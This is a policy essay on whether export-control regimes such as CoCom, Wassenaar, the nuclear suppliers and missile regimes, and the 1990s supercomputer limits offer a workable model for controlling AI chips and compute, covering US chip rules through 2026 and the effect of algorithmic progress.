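# How well the logic of strategic trade controls fits AI chips and computing power

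## What strategic trade controls are and how they came to be applied to AI chips

Governments use strategic trade controls to license exports that could add to the military strength of another state or group. The controls cover weapons and dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, telecommunications equipment and computers. During the Cold War the United States and its allies used them to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and groups of exporting states still use them to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the specialised chips that train and run AI models, with China as the main target. Some researchers want to go further and govern advanced AI in general through the computing power, or compute, that these chips supply.

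### A list, a licence, an end user and a check

A control starts with a government list that describes each item in technical terms, so that an exporter or a customs officer can tell whether a particular machine is covered. For computers and chips, the description usually includes a performance threshold above which the exporter needs a licence. The licence application names the item, the buyer and the end user, who will operate the item and may not be the buyer. Officials approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Their decision depends heavily on which review policy applies. American officials refuse applications subject to a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while "case-by-case review" has no default answer. After delivery, inspectors may visit to check whether the stated end user has the goods and what it is using them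 for.

The American rules for powerful computers in the 1990s had all of these parts. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers from 1996. Exports to Canada, Western Europe or Japan needed no licence. Exports to a riskier tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed one for computers above 2,000 million operations per second if the user was military, and above 7,000 million for any user.

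Finding out who would use the exports proved much harder than writing the control list. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer, without a licence, to a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. The computer was returned to the United States that November. Russia reportedly bypassed the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers into the site where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, it moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. China did not let the United States check on exports after delivery until 1998.

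### CoCom and the looser regime that followed

One government's export controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same goods from another country. To prevent this, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade.

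CoCom's delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate common control lists, which came to include computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. A related body, ChinCom, dealt with exports to China. Each government enforced the lists through its own law, but all had committed to the same lists, so in principle no member would lose a sale to an ally by refusing to export. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the committee for an exception. Exceptions generally needed unanimous consent, so any member could veto another's export. McLoughlin and Fergusson count this veto among CoCom's defining features. How much CoCom held back the Soviet military remains disputed.

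CoCom ended when its members could no longer agree on which destinations to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participants, including Russia, India and South Africa but not China, and names no target countries. Participants keep a common control list and tell one another what they have sold and refused to sell. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, which the others cannot overturn, and no rule prevents an "undercut", in which one member sells what another has just refused to sell. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has also obstructed updates to the list. The United States has therefore built its controls on China outside Wassenaar, alone or with a few allies at a time.

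Two narrower supplier regimes, in which exporting states apply common rules to one class of goods, were formed while CoCom existed and still operate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, covers nuclear material and equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles, drones and their components.

### What denial depends on

All these arrangements are based on the expectation that refusing a sale will leave the target without the capability, at least for some time. Several conditions must all hold for that to happen, and the computer controls that McLoughlin and Fergusson describe illustrate each one.

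- The good matters to security, and officials can recognise it. Powerful computers met this condition only in part: they help a state to simulate nuclear explosions, but the simulation also needs data from real tests, which few states have.
- Few can supply it. In 1984 the United States and Japan could settle the supercomputer trade between the two of them, because they were the two major makers.
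- The suppliers agree, and go on agreeing. In 1993 Washington loosened its limit under that agreement to 2,000 million operations per second. Tokyo protested and went no higher than 1,500 million.
- The target has no easy substitute. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 1999 that Chinese users were linking weaker computers together to gain power and speed.
- The target cannot soon make the good itself, or do without it. The designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules.

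Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. A longer list of controlled items catches more substitutes, but it also blocks more of the suppliers' trade, which strains their agreement. Lind and Mastanduno point out that firms and governments comply more readily with a control that disturbs little of their business. Refusing to sell also gives the target a reason to make the product itself, so a control can work for some years and then stop working even if the rules stay the same.

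### Compute governance and its three uses

Compute governance means using control or knowledge of compute to see, steer or limit what AI developers do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the input best suited to this. AI systems also need data and algorithms, but developers can easily share those, as well as finished models. Chips are physical objects, and a government can keep a user from getting them. It can also measure computing power. Outsiders can detect large-scale AI work because it takes thousands of chips, in data centres that draw a great deal of power. A few firms also dominate key steps of the supply chain, such as chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

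These properties bear on two of the conditions for denial, a recognisable good and few suppliers. They do not determine whether the suppliers will agree or how long the target will need the good. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and the feasibility problems they list include progress in algorithms and hardware, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities, and the incentives that controls create for evasion and for "decoupling" from the controlled supply chain.

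The paper distinguishes three uses of compute. Visibility is the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through an international chip registry or by requiring cloud companies to report how much compute goes into training. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when, and by whom. A government might direct computing power towards beneficial projects, spread it across countries, or try to change the overall pace of progress. Enforcement is the ability to make developers comply with rules, for example through physical limits on the links between chips, or through a lock that lets a risky training run start only if several parties consent. Some of these mechanisms still need fundamental research, and the paper's 19 authors differ widely on which would be desirable.

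Refusing an export mainly affects allocation, meaning who can build a system and when. It gives the government little visibility, since a refused buyer has no reason to report anything and good reason to hide whatever it obtains by other routes. It also imposes no safety rule on the developers who do get chips, although a government can back such a rule by threatening to cut off supply. An approved sale may do more for both visibility and safety, because officials can attach conditions to it. CoCom existed to deny exports, so its record is a guide to allocation but offers almost no guidance on a chip registry or a limit on training runs. Civil nuclear trade, in which suppliers grant access in return for inspection, looks like a closer analogy for those purposes.

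### The American chip controls since 2022

US restrictions initially targeted individual companies. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese telecommunications firms ZTE and Huawei off from American technology, and in 2018 Congress gave the president broad authority over exports with no expiry date. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, extended the restrictions to the whole of China by requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips there. In October 2023 the bureau kept that requirement, closed loopholes and added products and destinations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

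The rules of December 2024 further restricted China's ability to make its own chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explained that they were meant to reduce the risk that American technology would help China produce advanced chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* adds that they extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors.

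In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers, much like the computer rules of 1996, and it also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule has never been enforced.

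Policy on sales to China changed direction twice within a year. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits. Three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security followed five weeks later with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

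The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19, 2026. It extended US controls further, to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What China may buy now

Licensing for China still follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. Officials review applications to export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case if the chips go directly from the United States to users in China and the exporter meets certain conditions. They still apply a presumption of denial to more powerful chips, chips that reach China through another country, and chips bound for Chinese companies abroad.

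The conditions are strict on paper. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The end user must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country. The policy in effect rations this class of chip. The bureau's stated aim is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is far more modest than keeping the chips out of China.

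The US has approved far more AI chips for sale to China than have been delivered, so the number of chips licensed is a poor measure of how much computing power China has gained. The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia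 Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Congress may soon take part of the decision away from the bureau. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had cleared three export-control bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. One would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Only a presumption of denial now restricts such sales, and the bureau can revise it without prior notice, as it did for the H200 in January.

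## Whether AI chips can be controlled like nuclear material or missiles

Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Many AI governance proposals treat advanced chips as the equivalent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that several draw on the idea of controlling a physical input. Sastry and colleagues give the fullest account of why this approach might work for AI chips.

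### Four properties of compute

Large-scale training is detectable because it needs so much hardware and electricity. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. A government could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. An inspector who finds a data centre also needs reports from the owner to learn which models are on it.

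Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it. A chip busy with one user's work also cannot do another's. Published algorithms have neither feature, and the United States failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But the holder of a chip can also rent it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for customers who cannot legally buy the hardware. Excluding users therefore depends on data centre owners as well as exporters.

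Compute is also *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and rate them by operations per second, memory and the speed of the links between them. Finally, its supply is *concentrated*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

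All four are properties of hardware. Sastry and colleagues rate a finished model low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability, so controls that rely on these properties have to be applied before training is complete.

### From uranium ore to a trained model

An appendix to the same paper sets the two production chains side by side.

| | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ore | Raw materials for chips |
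| First process | Mining | Fabrication |
| Intermediate product | Yellowcake (uranium concentrate) | Chips |
| Second process | Enrichment | Training |
| Result | Low- or highly enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |

The supply chains for nuclear material and AI chips are both slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor them at several points. Nuclear controls rely mainly on accounting. Authorities record who produces the material, where it goes, and how its holders use and dispose of it, and inspectors check the records. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips in a similar way from the factory to the data centre.

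The table misplaces the chip in one respect, as its authors point out. Enrichment uses up yellowcake, whereas training uses chips to process data and leaves them intact. A chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This limits what accounting can do. Inspectors can measure the uranium entering and leaving an enrichment plant and look for a shortfall. They can also count the chips in a data centre, but even a complete count does not show what the chips have produced.

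The closest nuclear parallel is the control of enrichment capacity, which largely determines a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A similar calculation can estimate how long a cluster of chips needs to train an AI model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each of 20,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate, the cluster would take 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations a given AI capability needs, whereas physics roughly fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs.

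The supply of chips looks easier to control than the supply of nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one company performs some of the steps in making an advanced chip. This advantage applies only to the most advanced chips, because buyers who can manage with older ones have more sellers to choose from.

Sastry and colleagues also point out that few states have acquired nuclear weapons and no terrorist has used one, which they credit partly to the control regime. The regime's contribution is hard to measure, because many states that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to, such as American military protection. North Korea built one despite the controls, partly with the help of smuggling networks.

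### Denial by suppliers, or access in return for inspection

Nuclear controls combine two arrangements that AI proposals often treat as one. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporters agree on what to withhold without involving the buyer. Under safeguards, a state opens its nuclear accounts and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return it can buy fuel and equipment for peaceful use. Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty connects the two by allowing members to supply nuclear material or processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards.

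In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang borrow mainly from controls on nuclear material. They want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences that name the recipient and any planned transfer, officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped obsolete ones. These accounting measures are meant to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Between great powers, they rely on deterrence, with each side expecting its rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatened to give it lasting dominance. They also want to stop smuggling to China, which the American controls target, but their main argument for denying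 access to chips concerns much weaker actors.

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" follows the safeguards model. Its members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that met the standards of a new International AI Agency. The first stage would be a registry of individually numbered chips, which at first would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits and security features on the chips would come next, and members would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only after that. In one way, chips suit such a bargain better than uranium does. They go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile them, leave the agreement and stay at the frontier.

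The politics are less favourable. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and both stood to gain from stopping further spread. Even with inspectors, an agreement that left out China, the second-largest AI power, would look more like CoCom, the Cold War export-control group of the United States and its allies, than like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

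Other proposals mix the two arrangements. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), as Hatz describes it, would have members regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and jointly refuse chips to states that stayed outside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the shared control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement as a precedent, but it would also have an international body set quotas for individual buyers, and Wassenaar's members have never accepted anything like this. American policy on the H200 also grants access on conditions, but the Commerce Department sets them alone, and their purpose is to protect America's lead.

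Suppliers can refuse sales through their existing licensing offices, but safeguards for AI need instruments that mostly do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and compares several to IAEA practices: chip registries to nuclear material accounting, data centre visits to nuclear plant visits, and power monitoring to environmental sampling. The mechanisms that would reveal most to an inspector about a data centre's past activity, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of training, are among the least mature. The paper uses an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips.

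### The missile regime and its thresholds

The Missile Technology Control Regime is closer in form to the chip rules, because it also depends on a performance threshold. Its members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. They do not export the factories that make these systems. They review less capable systems and most components case by case. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors, and each member issues its own licences. China is not a member, though it has promised to follow some of the guidelines.

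Writers on compute governance hardly develop the comparison with this regime. Belfield lists it in a footnote with other export-control arrangements. Klyman and Piliero mention it once in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), as a limit on the means of delivering a nuclear weapon. Hatz's review does not discuss it, and Ansari considers nuclear, chemical and financial regimes instead.

Missile controls have a sounder threshold than chip controls, although sellers design products to fall just below both. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 kilometres, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the chip threshold. The Missile Technology Control Regime set its threshold at a range of 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms, which its founders took as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. A missile with that capability is as dangerous today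 as it was in 1987, but no comparable fact determines when a chip becomes dangerous. Users can also link weaker chips into a larger cluster with some loss of efficiency, as Chinese users did with computers in the 1990s, whereas nobody can join two missiles with a range of 150 kilometres into one that flies 300.

Thresholds for chip manufacturing have also proved fragile. American controls set the threshold at the 14/16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the manufacturer, SMIC, made it without the most advanced lithography machines by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures.

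Civilian uses are also easier to handle under the missile regime. Its members treat space rockets like missiles because the technology is much the same. They can do so because few customers want space rockets, whereas a great many want AI chips.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Hatz argues that the comparison still has value despite the differences between the two technologies, because nuclear history also provides concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but whether nuclear controls would work on chips depends on how each difference affects efforts to deny access or apply safeguards.

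**Chips give off no radiation.** Many methods of inspecting for nuclear material measure radioactive emissions, so border officials cannot use them to find chips. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a chip, unlike uranium, can report its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. A chip that failed this test could shut itself down.

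This works only while the chip's security features are intact, and a government with specialised laboratories could defeat them on individual chips. Ansari argues that such attacks would be too laborious to repeat on the thousands of chips in a large cluster, and that inspectors need signs of tampering more than they need an unbreakable chip. The chips' lack of radiation therefore looks manageable for large clusters. It is a much bigger problem for small numbers of chips, and a few dozen may be enough to run a model that someone else has trained.

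**Anyone can copy a released model.** Knowing how a bomb works is rarely enough to build one, because the builder still needs the fissile material. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away the product of the controlled process, as if people could copy enriched uranium for free. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limit of the analogy, and conclude that governments need strong security for weights and need rules in place before dangerous weights circulate. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a released model's safety restrictions with a little further training, and that many models only a generation behind the best are free to download.

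Chips still matter after a model's weights are released. Serving a model to large numbers of users takes thousands of chips, and developers already use more computing power to run models than to train them. A state that wants to use AI throughout its economy and armed forces therefore needs chips in bulk, but a terrorist group that wants one capable assistant does not. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to deny chips to such groups, the kind of actor that released weights help most. They also propose measures to keep dangerous weights secure, which probably matter more against terrorists.

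**AI is general-purpose.** Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can operate without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly this basis. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This makes it more intrusive to separate good uses from bad. A government can monitor reactors without monitoring everyone who uses their electricity, but it would have to monitor the people who use AI chips.

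In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the nuclear half of this contrast. She writes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreement about where the line was, and that states drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation. Klyman and Piliero, for example, say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, yet France reprocesses spent fuel from its power stations on a commercial scale. So governments may still be able to agree on a line for AI even though there is no natural one, and the European Union already places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But nuclear negotiators could use enrichment levels as evidence of purpose, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. The size of a training run roughly indicates how capable a model is, but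 not what its users intend to do with it.

Belfield would limit the damage by controlling only data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. That spares most of the electronics trade, but the controlled chips are still general-purpose, so a country that cannot buy them cannot use them for medical research any more than for weapons research. Denial is still possible, but the chips' wide range of uses makes it more damaging to both the sellers and the target.

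Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that chips may not be scarce enough to control like nuclear material, and that a small amount of AI is not like a single bomb. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. In their view, enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition but chips do not, because smugglers already move chips, Chinese firms can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

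Nuclear material is less scarce than this suggests, since uranium ore is fairly common. Most states lack the industrial capacity to enrich it, but Pakistan and North Korea acquired that capacity despite the controls. The capacity to make advanced chips is, if anything, harder to copy. The larger difference is that a state can still make bomb material with 1970s centrifuge technology, whereas a state that learns to make today's chips must keep advancing as chips improve.

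The argument about value is stronger, though it also gives denial some support. Kahn and Horowitz point out that even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A nuclear control has therefore failed if it lets through enough material for one bomb, while a leaky chip control can still leave its target with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. But no government can ever declare the job of controlling chips finished. Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls can delay competitors from catching up. They also allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make the stakes all-or-nothing again. Hendrycks and colleagues start from that prospect, and much of the disagreement over the nuclear analogy is about how likely it is.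 If progress stays gradual, the value of a chip control depends on how long it can delay competitors.

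## Whether controls on a commercial technology can keep up with progress

The best evidence on how long a chip control can last comes from American controls on high-performance computers in the 1990s. As with AI chips, those computers were commercial products that improved every year, and the government used a performance threshold to decide which ones needed a licence.

### The computer limits of 1996 to 2002

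Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. They calculated the rating from the hardware, mainly from how many operations the processors could perform each second and how many bits each operation handled. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart explain in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that the measure was meant to be simple and independent of software. It therefore took little account of memory or the links between computers, which often matter as much as raw speed.

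The 1996 controls sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies faced no limit on the computers they could buy. Second-tier countries, such as South Korea and Poland, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS, and fourth-tier countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. McLoughlin and Fergusson record how the limits rose for the third tier, which included China and Russia.

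| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | same limit |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | same limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | same limit |

The civilian limit rose about 27 times in six years, doubling roughly every 15 months. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed an export licence for China eight years earlier.

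The military uses that had justified the control did not need more computing power as commercial computers got faster. Simulating a nuclear blast took about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS, and modelling a nuclear weapon in three dimensions took 46,000 to 76,000. By 2002 a Chinese buyer could get enough computing power for either without a licence.

Technical progress was only part of the reason the limits rose. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes how American manufacturers lobbied to raise the limits once their workstations reached them, and won nearly every dispute in the early Clinton years.

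A control can also fail when its threshold is up to date, as happened when computers reached the Russian weapons site Arzamas-16 and the Chinese army institute in Changsha. The separate civilian limit made exporters responsible for judging who the buyer was. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, points out that in China this could require information that only the US government had. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

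### When a computer becomes uncontrollable

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues to help them set the 1996 limits. It starts from three premises that must all hold for a computer control to make sense:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need powerful computers, and weaker ones solve them badly or not at all.
- Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
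- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

The authors think all three held during the Cold War. A supercomputer then was a large machine, made in small numbers, and its owner needed the manufacturer's help to keep it running. By 1995 workstation makers were selling cabinets that held many ordinary microprocessors. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars and add processors later without telling anyone. Manufacturers sold thousands of these machines, often through dealers, and a second-hand market developed about two years after a model's launch.

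On this basis the study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in mid-1995. It expected that level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A sensible limit had to be above that level but below the computing power needed for the military uses that officials still hoped to prevent. One group of those uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, so the range was narrow, and the study recommended that the government recalculate it every year.

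GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for its floor. The study's sources, for example, put the number of machines a manufacturer could track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The government therefore raised its limits partly because it judged that enforcement was no longer worth the cost, without proof that enforcement had failed. A 1998 Stanford follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still described the controls as viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

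Linking many weaker computers into a cluster made the floor harder to define. Workstations, network cables and free software were all impossible to control, so clusters built from them were too. But ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the internal links of an integrated machine. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations did well on problems that divide into independent parts, such as image analysis, and badly on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange data.

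James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, cites this history to argue against today's chip controls. He says buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining weaker chips, and steady technical progress forced officials to keep updating the thresholds. The controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he says now ranks third in the world in overall production. He expects the current controls to strengthen Chinese AI and chipmaking in the same way. He accepts that controls can make an opponent's programmes costlier and less capable, but argues that this effect is too small to make up for the damage to American industry.

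The first two points fit the record well. It is harder to know how much of China's investment was a response to the controls, because Beijing had other reasons to want a chip industry. India is a clearer case. Its engineers resented the price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them, and by 1992 they had built their own, the Param 8600. But they built it from Western microprocessors that anyone could buy, whereas today's rules restrict the processors themselves.

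### How the rules measure an AI chip

American rules now rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score either way. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

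989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applies the strictest controls to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more.

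The density test stops manufacturers from evading the controls by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H200's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could link them together again. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and the chips would still be controlled. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get each chip's TPP below 1,600.

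Nvidia still found a gap. The 2023 rule has a second, milder band of controls, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia's H20 falls just below both thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It was slow for training but had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model. Neither test measured memory, a defect they shared with MTOPS.

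Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered chip sales to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau's example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of 20,800. As with the Itanium server in 2002, officials seem to have set these limits to fit products already on the market. The TPP threshold for presumed denial has risen more than fourfold in a little over two years, though weaker data-centre chips still need a licence.

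### What is different about AI chips

By the Stanford study's criteria, a single AI chip looks about as hard to control as a 1995 workstation. It is small, manufacturers sell it in very large numbers, and it will eventually reach the second-hand market. A cluster of 20,000 chips is more like a Cold War supercomputer, because few buyers can afford one and only specialists can build and run it. Controls therefore have a better chance of limiting large clusters than of keeping any particular chip out of a country.

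It is also easier than it was in the 1990s to control advanced chips without restricting mass-market ones. Supercomputer makers then used the same processors as office workstations, so a strict limit would have covered both. AI developers mostly use chips made for data centres, and the 2023 rule exempts other chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. The industry is also more concentrated. At least five American companies designed competitive microprocessors in 1995, whereas Nvidia now dominates AI chips.

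The effect of clustering is less clear. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips in any case, and they must exchange data constantly, so a developer with weaker chips needs more chips, fast links and electricity, which raises costs. But engineers now know how to make very large clusters work, which they did not in 1995, and limiting the performance of each chip does not limit a cluster's total computing power. A country with plenty of electricity and a supply of mediocre chips can make up for much of the difference in quality.

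### Better algorithms reduce the need for chips

All these thresholds measure hardware, but the amount of hardware a task needs also changes. Goodman and colleagues noticed that the computing power needed for a given military problem tended to fall as algorithms improved. The same happens in AI, but much faster. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

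At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. If a control leaves a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs for a given capability, better algorithms make up the difference after *t* years, where 6ᵗ = 10, so *t* ≈ 1.29, or about 15 months. Leaving it with a hundredth of the compute would add only another 15 months.

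The real delay could be longer. The calculation assumes that the restricted developer learns of each improvement immediately, but leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. It also assumes that the improvements work as well in small training runs as in large ones. However, it leaves out any growth in the developer's chip supply, which would shorten the delay.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under five months. The US government has approved more than seven times that number of chips for Tencent alone.

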